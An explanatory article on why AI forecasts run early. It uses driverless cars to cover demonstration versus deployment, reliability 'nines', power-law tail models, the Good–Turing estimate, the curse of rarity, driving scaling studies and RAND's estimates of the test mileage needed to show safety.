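# The long tail in AI progress: why confident timelines for one application often come out too early

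## What is the long tail, and when does a forecast overshoot?

In AI, the long tail is the many kinds of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of those a system encounters in use. AI systems have often been able to handle the common situations by their first successful public demonstration, and their developers have then spent years on the rare ones. A forecast that extrapolates from that demonstration can therefore predict a release date that passes with no product on the market. Driverless cars are the most familiar example and the easiest one from which to learn the subject's vocabulary.

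In about 2013, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, took Andrej Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto, California. Karpathy is a computer scientist who later led Tesla's AI work on automated driving, from 2017 to 2022. He described the ride in a talk in June 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025), it lasted about half an hour, covered highways and streets, and needed no human intervention. He came away thinking that self-driving was "imminent". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), though, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the ride was in "2014 or something like that".

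Waymo's driverless service began in San Francisco in 2022 and reached Los Angeles two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The service was slow to spread but then grew quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, and by November 2026 Waymo was running in 15 US cities. In January 2025, however, the public service still did not use freeways, according to TidBITS's *Waymo robotaxis offer a glimpse of the future of driving* (2025), so a paying customer could not repeat the highway part of the drive Karpathy had taken about eleven years earlier.

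### Demonstration, deployment and operating domain

Karpathy's ride was a demonstration, meaning a successful showing under chosen or limited conditions. In a look back at the project's first decade, Smithsonian Magazine described test runs on carefully chosen routes in sunny cities with wide avenues. A perfect demonstration is weaker evidence than it seems to the passenger, because a car that fails on one ride in ten will still give nine passengers out of ten a faultless trip.

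Deployment is regular use by the public or by customers without a person watching each action. Waymo (2026) made the same distinction when it announced a new round of investment in February, writing that it was "no longer proving a concept" and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. The distinction is not always so clear. The same Smithsonian article called Waymo's 600 cars "ready for prime time" when the riders were a test pool of 400 people in Phoenix.

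A deployed system's operating domain is the set of places, hours, weather and tasks in which its makers let it work alone. Engineers call this the "operational design domain". *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, defines it as the operating conditions for which a system's makers designed it. In early November 2026, Waymo's domain in Los Angeles was a zone of about 210 square miles, plus three newly added South Bay neighbourhoods, with no rides to or from the international airport.

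The domain matters to forecasts because a company can choose it. A company that keeps its cars off freeways and out of snow can open a service without having dealt with either, and so avoids a good part of the long tail. But the domain's limits don't always reflect what the cars can do. SAE International notes that revenue and risk management may also set them. The Los Angeles airport authority, for example, has said that it would bring Waymo in once a much-delayed train to the terminals opens.

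### What the tail is made of

In one example from SAE International, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over but turns out to be an empty bag. In another, a car comes to unannounced roadworks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision, and a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Karpathy mentions people who put traffic cones on the cars.

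None of these situations looks very hard on its own, but the trouble is that there are so many. To use invented figures, if there were a thousand kinds and each came up once in a million miles, a car would run into one of them about every thousand miles. Most human drivers would meet any particular kind once in a lifetime, if at all, but a large fleet would meet it often. Waymo reports that its cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week.

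### Supervised and unsupervised driving

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, at Level 1 a feature either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because within its operating domain the system can also bring the car to a safe state by itself. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, so the car can go wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could drive.

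We can tell little about how much of the tail a system covers from its automation level unless we also know the domain it operates in. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades. SAE's standard also advises against the term "self-driving", because people use it both for cars with nobody in them and for cars whose driver is still responsible for everything.

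The most important distinction for forecasting is between supervised and unsupervised driving. In SAE International's sense, a supervisor monitors the system, responds when it does something wrong and does whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. Software that makes a serious mistake every few hundred miles may be a pleasant aid to an attentive driver who can correct it, but it would endanger the public with nobody in the driver's seat. So supervised trips can go well long before the software is ready to drive unsupervised. Electrek reported that when Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to press a kill switch.

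Waymo calls the idea of reaching full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system "a false summit". It argues that cars driving alone run into situations that a human supervisor would have handled without noticing. The argument is plausible, but Waymo is not neutral, since it competes with Tesla, which sells a driver-assistance system and is trying to make it work unsupervised.

Driverless services still use people for remote assistance, which means advising or directing a vehicle from a distance when it cannot proceed alone, for instance by telling it that the bag is empty. SAE International distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, and does not count remote driving as automation. A service still counts as a deployment if it uses occasional remote assistance, but not if somebody watches every car continuously. Karpathy suspects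 that more people help run driverless cars than passengers imagine, though he told Patel that he had no specific knowledge of Waymo's system.

### Why percentages mislead

Engineers count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, even though the second adds nine percentage points to the success rate and the third adds only 0.9. The table applies this arithmetic to a service with 500,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's volume in 2026. The success rates are illustrative and aren't based on Waymo's actual record.

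| Rides without a failure | Gain in percentage points | Failed rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 50,000 |
| 99% | 9 | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 50 |

At 99%, the work will look almost finished to someone who follows the first column, but not to someone responsible for the third.

Tesla's driver-assistance system shows the same thing with rough real figures. In June 2025, Electrek estimated that the system drove a few hundred miles between critical disengagements, when a person has to take over to avert something serious, and judged that a true Level 4 system would need tens of thousands. Using 300 and 30,000 miles as round numbers, the share of miles without a critical disengagement would have to rise from about 99.67% to about 99.997%. That is a gain of a third of a percentage point, but it requires a hundredfold cut in failures, or two more nines of reliability.

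A count of nines is meaningful only with a stated unit and a definition of failure. If trouble on one mile is independent of trouble on the next, a car that gets through 99% of miles without trouble gets through only about 90% of ten-mile rides, so two nines per mile is one nine per ride. The definition of failure matters too, because stopping in confusion to wait for help is a different kind of failure from hitting someone. Companies and their critics can therefore quote very different figures for the same vehicles without lying.

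### Early misses and late misses

A forecast overshoots when its date passes before the event happens. This is an early miss, because the forecast date was too early. In a late miss, the event happens before the forecast date.

Tesla has made a forecast whose outcome is not yet known. On its third-quarter 2026 earnings call, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla may let customers' cars drive without supervision in the United States in the second quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays a report by Electrek. The forecast will have been too early if this happens in the autumn of 2027 and too late if it happens in February. Owners would be able to add their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi network only inside the zones where it already runs, which cover parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly leave out highways. The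 forecast should therefore be judged by whether it comes true in those zones, not on every road in the country.

Sceptics can also get the timing wrong, by predicting too late a date. Electrek wrote in June 2025 that Tesla was "a few years away" at best from true Level 4 driving. Fourteen months later Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the Austin cars appeared to be operating fully autonomously, and by the end of September 2026 Tesla was claiming nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision. If Level 4 means driving alone in a small zone, Electrek's forecast appears to have been too late. The forecast is harder to judge by Electrek's own test, which was tens of thousands of miles between critical disengagements. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported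 Tesla's claim in July that its unsupervised cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", but an incident is not the same as a disengagement, and the claim rests on Tesla's own account.

Vague forecasts can't be scored. Karpathy's "imminent" came with no date, although few people would use the word for something nine years away. Company targets are also hard to score as forecasts, because a company may set a target that it thinks it will probably miss. In March 2026 Waymo was aiming for more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026), but that doesn't show how likely Waymo thought it was to get there.

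Whether a forecast was too early can depend on which event it is taken to predict. Karpathy says self-driving is "not even near done", because he means driving at such a scale that people no longer bother to get a licence. By a looser definition, a public service in one large city, self-driving had arrived in San Francisco by 2022. A forecast of "driverless cars by 2022" was therefore correct if it meant a service in one city, but too early if it meant driving at the scale Karpathy describes.

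### Three claims that need separate evidence

Programmers noticed the pattern well before driverless cars. The ninety-ninety rule, a joke usually credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs and made popular by Jon Bentley in a 1985 magazine column, holds that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Douglas Hofstadter, writing about chess computers in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), gave his own law that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. These are separate claims, the first about the work and the second about the person estimating it.

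People who argue from driverless cars to AI at large tend to claim that the last gains in reliability are slow and that forecasters fail to allow for this, and to conclude that general AI will come later than its advocates say. (General AI means, roughly, a system able to do most of the work that people do with their minds, though definitions differ.) All three points appear in Karpathy's conversation with Patel. He describes a "march of nines", in which every added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He recalls fifteen years of reputable people getting their predictions wrong. He expects it to take about a decade before AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can do the job of an employee or an intern.

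Evidence for the engineering claim that the last gains are slow would be failure rates measured over several years, alongside the effort that went into lowering them. Karpathy recalls that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there. He was well placed to know, but this figure is from memory rather than measured data.

A long tail does not by itself show that forecasters tend to name dates that are too early, because an engineer who knows the tail is long can name a later date. Showing that forecasters as a group have this tendency would require a collection of dated forecasts that was not selected for famous failures and that includes forecasts that came true and forecasts that were too late. Even a clear pattern of forecasts that were too early could have a cause other than the long tail. Karpathy himself attributes much of the talk of very short timelines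 to fundraising and attention-seeking.

The claim about general AI needs the most evidence, because it could be false even if the other two are true of cars. Supporting it requires showing that general AI resembles driving in the ways that made self-driving slow to develop, and that its advocates have not already lengthened their timelines to allow for the tail. Karpathy himself ties the gap between demonstration and product to tasks where failure has severe consequences, and he grants that many jobs are not like that. Patel suggested to him that current models come with much of the perception and common sense that driving teams had to build from scratch, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy doubted how much of those abilities the models really provide, but he agreed that software should spread much faster than anything that has to touch the physical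 world. He said his estimate of a decade for agents was an intuition from experience: "it just feels like a decade to me."

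## Why does each further nine take so much work?

How much work a further nine takes depends mostly on how often each kind of rare situation occurs. If a few dozen kinds cause nearly all the failures, developers can work through them and finish. But if there are hundreds of thousands of kinds, each of which hardly ever comes up, a company can fix every failure its cars encounter and barely improve. A simple mathematical model quantifies the difference and shows what would have to be true for every nine to take the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims.

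### A model of the tail

Suppose the unusual situations a driverless car meets fall into kinds, such as an empty bag in the lane or a traffic cone on the bonnet, and that the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), where s is a constant greater than 1. This is a power law, and a smaller s means a heavier tail. At s = 3 the tenth most common kind is a thousand times rarer than the most common, but at s = 1.5 it is only about 32 times rarer. Suppose also that the car fails the first time it meets each kind, and that engineers then fix that kind for good.

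Let n be the exposure, counted as the number of unusual situations the cars have met so far. A kind that makes up a share p of these situations should have come up about np times, so the cars have almost certainly met the kinds with p well above 1/n and almost certainly haven't met those with p well below it. Since p is proportional to k^(−s), the boundary lies at a rank K that grows as n^(1/s). The unseen mass is the total probability of the kinds beyond K, which the cars haven't met yet. Summing k^(−s) over those ranks gives a total proportional to K^(1−s), so the unseen mass shrinks as n^(−(1−1/s)).

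In this model the car fails only in kinds of situation it hasn't met before, so the unseen mass is also its failure rate in unusual situations. Adding a nine means cutting that rate tenfold, which takes 10^(s/(s−1)) times the exposure. The table gives this factor for several tails. The figures are calculated from assumed distributions and don't describe any real fleet.

| Tail | Unseen mass falls as | Total exposure needed for one more nine | Total kinds fixed for one more nine |
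|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (each kind half as common as the one before) | roughly 1/n | about 10 times | 3 or 4 more |
| s = 3 | n^(−2/3) | about 32 times | about 3 times as many |
| s = 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | 10 times as many |
| s = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 100 times as many |

If s = 2, the most common kind accounts for about 61% of unusual situations, the next for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%, since the shares have to add up to 1. After 100 unusual situations, the engineers have fixed roughly 13 kinds, and the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 7%. After 10,000, they have fixed roughly 140 kinds and the chance is about 0.7%. After a million, they have fixed roughly 1,400 kinds and the chance is about 0.07%.

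With the first hundred situations, the car can handle 93% of the unusual situations it meets. The next 9,900 add about six percentage points, and the 990,000 after that add about 0.6.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate the unseen mass without knowing s by using the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a company logs 1,000 unusual situations and sorts them into 43 kinds, 22 of which came up only once. The estimate is 22/1,000, so about 2.2% of future unusual situations should be of a kind that isn't in the log.

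A kind with share p turns up exactly once in n observations with probability np(1−p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1−p)^(n−1), which is exactly the expected unseen mass after n−1 observations. This holds whatever the shape of the tail. If the tail follows a power law, the share of observed kinds seen only once settles near 1/s, so 22 out of 43 would suggest an s of about 2.

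The estimate of how likely a car is to meet a new kind of object depends on how engineers sort the log. It will be higher if they treat every odd object in the road as its own kind than if they group them all as debris. The estimate also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is false when a service built in Phoenix opens somewhere with snow.

### When driving, failing and fixing stalls

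Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, illustrated the problem in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a test programme of a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each comes up once every 100 million miles. The test will meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, the developers will fix them all.

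If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each comes up on average once in 100 billion miles, and a billion-mile test will meet about 1% of them. If the developers fix all of the thousand or so kinds they find, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Because the two cars start with the same failure rate, their developers need something more, such as the Good–Turing estimate, to tell which situation they are in. Each test programme would log about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost certainly none would be the only one of its kind in the log, but with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be (arithmetic).

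Koopman called this obstacle a "heavy tail ceiling" in a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. He argued that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. Cars would also need to recognise when they were in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe in it.

In the power-law model, the failure rate keeps falling, but more and more slowly, so "ceiling" is slightly too strong a word. Progress would stop altogether if new kinds of situation appeared as fast as engineers dealt with old ones. That could happen, because road layouts, vehicles and local habits change, and a company encounters more new kinds of situation when it expands into new cities.

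It isn't certain that the tail of driving situations is this heavy. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. There is better evidence about a related quantity. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how far the acceleration of human-driven and automated vehicles strayed from a neural network's predictions. Accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction were on average about 70,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies, and a power law fitted much better. So assuming thin tails in driving is probably a serious mistake. But the study's exponents can't be used in the table above, because they describe the size of deviations, while s describes how often different kinds of situation occur. The exponents also vary a great deal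 between datasets.

In 2026, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* raised a further objection to the tail model, which assumes that engineers can fix any kind of edge case they have met. Koopman points out that retraining might not work. He cites a Wired report from March 2026 on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects, though he says this is speculation, that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions. His reason is that it is hard to work out which new data will remove an unwanted behavior from such a network.

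He also describes how companies have remote assistants help with cases the car can't resolve, rather than waiting until it can handle everything. If a car recognised nine out of ten unfamiliar situations and got adequate help in time, its failure rate would fall tenfold without any further exposure to such situations. But recognising them is difficult. Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they haven't been trained for, and he considers this problem far from solved.

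### The curse of rarity

The tail model also assumes that one encounter is enough to fix a kind. An engineer who writes a rule by hand may need only one example, but a neural network usually needs many. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng of the University of Michigan gave a mathematical reason for this in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022 preprint; later version in Nature Communications, 2024). They argued that rare events are hard to learn from even when the training data contains them.

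During training, software computes a gradient for each example, which describes how a small change in the network's parameters would alter its performance. It then averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Liu and Feng divide the examples into critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, and ordinary ones. They assume that the gradients from ordinary examples average out to zero, so these examples teach the network nothing about safety. In any actual batch, however, these gradients don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise.

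Suppose that a share r of the examples in the data are critical. A developer could estimate the gradient by averaging over all the examples, or by counting the ordinary ones as zero so that only the critical ones contribute. Both methods give the right answer on average, but Liu and Feng show that using all the examples makes the variance at least 1/r times as large. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the developer would need at least a million times as much data to get an equally precise gradient.

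The factor of 1/r depends on the assumption that the squared size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Roughly, an empty road has to produce as large a gradient as a near miss. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's parameters are still random. It is less plausible later, since a network that already handles empty roads well should get only small gradients from them. If the squared gradients of ordinary examples were on average a thousandth of those of critical ones, the penalty at r = 10^(−6) would be about a thousand instead of a million. Without the assumption, Liu and Feng prove only that the variance from using all the data is no smaller than the variance from using only the critical examples.

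One obvious remedy is to train only on the critical examples, but somebody has to find them first. Liu and Feng point out that crash recordings aren't enough, because training also requires near misses in which the car responded correctly. Much of a crash recording before the dangerous manoeuvre may also be uninformative.

The curse of rarity is a different problem from the unseen mass, because a company could have a recording of every kind of situation and still have trouble training a network on the rarest ones.

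### The march of nines

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." This is compatible with the tail model if exposure grows exponentially. The two seem to conflict because, in the model, each nine takes a fixed multiple of all the exposure so far, and therefore more than the last one took.

Suppose s = 2, so each further nine takes 100 times as much exposure. If a company's cumulative driving grows tenfold every year, it gains a nine every two years. If its cumulative driving only doubles every year, a nine takes about 6.6 years. If the tenfold growth stopped and the fleet kept driving at the rate it had reached, the next nine would take about 43 years. Gaining nines at a steady pace is therefore a sign that the company is scaling up very fast, and we shouldn't expect that pace to continue once the fleet stops growing.

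Waymo's paid rides rose about tenfold between May 2024 and 2026. At s = 2, tenfold growth in exposure adds half a nine, so at this pace each further nine would take roughly four years. This estimate is a calculation that depends on the assumed value of s.

Karpathy recalls Tesla gaining two or three nines in about five years. By the same calculation, that would have required exposure to grow by a factor of ten thousand to a million at s = 2, or a hundred to a thousand with a thin tail. A millionfold increase is hard to believe, even for a company that can collect data from its customers' cars. If his memory is right, Tesla's engineers were probably either dealing with a thinner tail than s = 2 or learning more from each encounter than the model allows. They may also have been at an early stage, when much of the trouble came from ordinary driving.

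Nines that take equal time can still take different amounts of work. At s = 2, the number of kinds fixed has to grow tenfold with every nine. If work means diagnosing and repairing individual problems, the work per nine is constant only when the tail is thin. With a heavy tail, keeping it constant would require each repair to take much less work as the number of repairs grew, for instance through software that finds similar recordings and retrains the network with little human help. Karpathy didn't say how he measures work, so his claim could be about calendar time, staff effort or something looser.

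As a robotaxi fleet grows, its total failures can rise even while each ride gets safer. If rides increase a hundredfold and failures per ride fall tenfold, the fleet has ten times as many failures, and the public could see more stories about them. Koopman expects more trouble from edge cases as companies scale up, and he could be right even if the cars don't get any worse.

### Can one fix cover many kinds?

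The tail model has so far assumed that every kind of situation needs its own fix. But a car that learns to drive over an empty bag may also learn something about cardboard and leaves. If each fix covered ten neighbouring kinds in the ranking, the effect in the model would be the same as multiplying the exposure by ten, which at s = 2 adds half a nine. That gain comes only once, and the next nine would still take 100 times the exposure. For each nine to take less than that, a fix would have to cover more and more kinds as the system improved.

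In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes tested how much it helps to add training examples of scenarios a driving network handles badly. They collected about 4 million recordings of human driving and sorted them into 23 types of scenario. They then doubled the number of training examples for each of two types on which their network did badly, while keeping the total amount of data the same. The error in the network's planned path in those scenarios fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

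The extra examples numbered only in the hundreds or thousands. Over the whole dataset, error fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, which implies that doubling all the data would cut the average error by about 12%. For these two types, a small number of well-chosen recordings therefore reduced error about as much as doubling a dataset of millions would on average. Targeted data can help when someone knows where a network is weak, but it did not fully fix the weakness here, since at least two thirds of the error remained even after the quadrupling.

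Zheng and colleagues also report that, with more data, their networks began to combine things they had learnt separately, which let them plan for new scenes and actions. This kind of generalisation could grow with scale, as it would have to for each further nine to take less work.

Combinations of familiar objects can also make the tail longer, as an example from Koopman shows. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and go once the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable training set will include people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on the relationship between them. Studies of scaling in driving are the most relevant evidence so far on which effect is larger.

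### What scaling studies measure

The error figures from Zheng and colleagues come from open-loop tests, which compare the path a network proposes with the path a human driver actually took. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator and has to cope with the results of its own actions. This is much closer to measuring the reliability that nines are meant to express, but the closed-loop results did not follow the power law seen in the open-loop tests. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The closed-loop test had only 100 scenarios, so it is weak evidence about rare events.

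Researchers at NVIDIA and several universities also found that each further improvement would take much more data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a deliberately simple network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that reducing the error in the predicted final position by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving data, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000.

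Most of the steepness that makes these numbers look like a long tail comes from a floor in the fitted curve. The error can't go below this floor however much data the network gets. The published parameters imply that the best network was already close enough to the floor that it could improve by at most about 7%. The floor probably had more to do with the network than with the road, because a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192.

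In closed-loop tests on two simulated highways with little traffic, the average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the network learning by copying human drivers. These drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so the network gets few examples of how to recover from a small mistake, even with more hours of good driving.

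Waymo researchers got a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used about 447,000 hours of human driving, more than fifty times as much as NVIDIA's team, to train 84 networks with amounts of computing power that varied more than a hundredfold. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenarios fell as a power law in training compute, plus a constant for failures that further scaling wouldn't remove. Their networks also had an easier task than NVIDIA's, because they received the positions and speeds of other road users instead of raw camera images.

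Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scenario as failed if the simulated car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A car that waited too long would count as a failure, as would one that hit somebody. So the curve shows that larger networks drive more like people, but not how fast collisions in particular decline.

Baniodeh and colleagues also found that, for the same computing budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and used correspondingly more data. They hypothesize that this is partly because a driving network needs more examples to capture less common driving situations.

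*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports this levelling-off. Networks that learnt by imitating drivers improved in simulation as the researchers added training scenes, then approached a plateau at around 20,000 scenes. The measures included collisions and driving off the road. Networks that learnt by trial and error in the simulator (reinforcement learning) had almost stopped improving by 10,000 scenes.

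We should not read s off these curves, because the average error in a planned path is not a failure rate. It comes mostly from ordinary driving, and 92% of NVIDIA's data consisted of keeping to a lane. If it were a failure rate, Zheng and colleagues' exponent of −0.188 would correspond to an s of about 1.2, and a tenfold cut would take about 200,000 times the data. A proper test of the tail model would need counts of real failures, sorted by kind, as the miles accumulated, and none of these four studies has them. The studies do show that more of the same data can stop helping well before the car is safe, and that the choice of data, network size and training method all affect when this happens.

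### Making rare events common in simulation

If dangerous events are too rare on the road, engineers can produce them in a simulator, where an accident hurts no one. But these events are still rare in ordinary random simulation. Estimating the probability p of an event to within a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about 100 million runs.

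*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling to reduce the number of simulations needed to estimate how often dangerous events occur. The software repeatedly adjusts the simulated traffic to make dangerous encounters more frequent. It then weights each result to correct for how much more likely the adjustment made it, so the final estimate still applies to normal traffic. On a simulated highway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. Simulations can also run faster than real time and on many processors at once, which multiplied the gain.

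A twentyfold gain in exposure would add about two thirds of a nine at s = 2 (arithmetic). But importance sampling can make an event more frequent only if the simulator can produce it. O'Kelly and colleagues based the behaviour of their simulated drivers on recordings of highway traffic, which would yield plenty of sudden braking but no police officers directing cars by hand. Koopman made the same objection in 2018, saying that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

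Simulation therefore helps more with the curse of rarity than with the unseen mass. Once engineers know about a kind of situation, they can generate thousands of variations and train on those instead of waiting for them to occur. But Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few other road users.

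### Knowledge from outside driving

Large pretrained models are the most serious challenge to the tail model, because they may handle situations that no car in the fleet has encountered. They are trained on a great deal of text and images, which include floods, parades and people in costume. For this reason Patel expected bringing AI into a new field to be more like taking an existing driverless car to a new city than like starting again, though Karpathy wasn't convinced.

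In the tail model, pretraining counts as exposure that the company didn't have to get by driving. If it were equivalent to a billion miles of driving, it would be an enormous advantage to a company with a million miles of its own but a minor one to a company with a hundred billion. It would bring the first nines sooner, perhaps much sooner, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the work needed for later ones. Reducing that work would require the model to reason through situations unlike anything in its training data, whether from driving or elsewhere.

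The scaling studies don't show whether current models can do this, because all four trained their networks to drive from driving data and none built on a large language model. Waymo has built a research model called EMMA on Google's Gemini, but Naumann and colleagues noted in 2025 that work of this kind, including EMMA, had mentioned scaling only briefly and had not derived a formal scaling relationship. To find out how many nines pretraining adds, researchers would have to leave some kinds of situation out of the driving data, then compare how often cars with and without pretraining fail in those situations.

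## How much use does it take to show that rare failures are gone?

A driverless car can be safe enough for the public well before anyone can show that it is. When a rare failure hasn't happened for a while, the engineers may have fixed it, or it may not have come up. The rarer the failure, the farther the cars have to drive before a clean record is good evidence that it's fixed. For deaths on the road, that distance is hundreds of millions of miles.

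### The zero-failure bound

If a car has a probability r of a certain failure on each mile, and the miles are independent, its chance of driving n miles without that failure is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that this chance is only 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. Showing that a car fails less than once in a million miles therefore takes about three million miles without a failure.

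Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes ten times as many miles without a failure to demonstrate, whatever the shape of the tail. Strictly, the miles driven while engineers were still finding and fixing failures don't count, because those miles tested an earlier version of the car.

A tester who stops too soon can miss a rare failure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proved in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a tester who takes only 1/p samples to look for a failure of probability p will miss it at least 13.5% of the time. When p is small, the figure is about 37%.

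In July 2026, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, a human driver would have about a 29% chance of covering that distance without one. Showing that Tesla's cars beat that rate would take about 920,000 miles with no injury crashes. By the end of September, Tesla was claiming nearly 2 million miles, which would be enough if they were also free of injury crashes.

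### What RAND calculated

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the bound to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

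The 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a car that was really twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one (arithmetic).

Their better-known figure of 8.8 billion miles is how much driving it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars. But deciding whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers doesn't require such a precise estimate.

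For that comparison, they calculated the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%.

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
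| Rate lower than the human rate, if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### Larger fleets and larger improvements

RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive about 22 million miles a year. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take 42 years.

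The size of the improvement matters even more than the size of the fleet. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 580 million miles would give about an 87% chance of showing that they were safer, with up to two deaths allowed (arithmetic). RAND's figure of 11 billion miles applies only to a car that is slightly safer than human drivers.

Companies haven't waited for this kind of proof. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), reports that Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles with no human driver in 2020, the year the company opened its public driverless service in Phoenix. The RAND figures therefore explain why the argument over safety continues for years after a service opens, but they can't explain why driverless services opened later than people expected.

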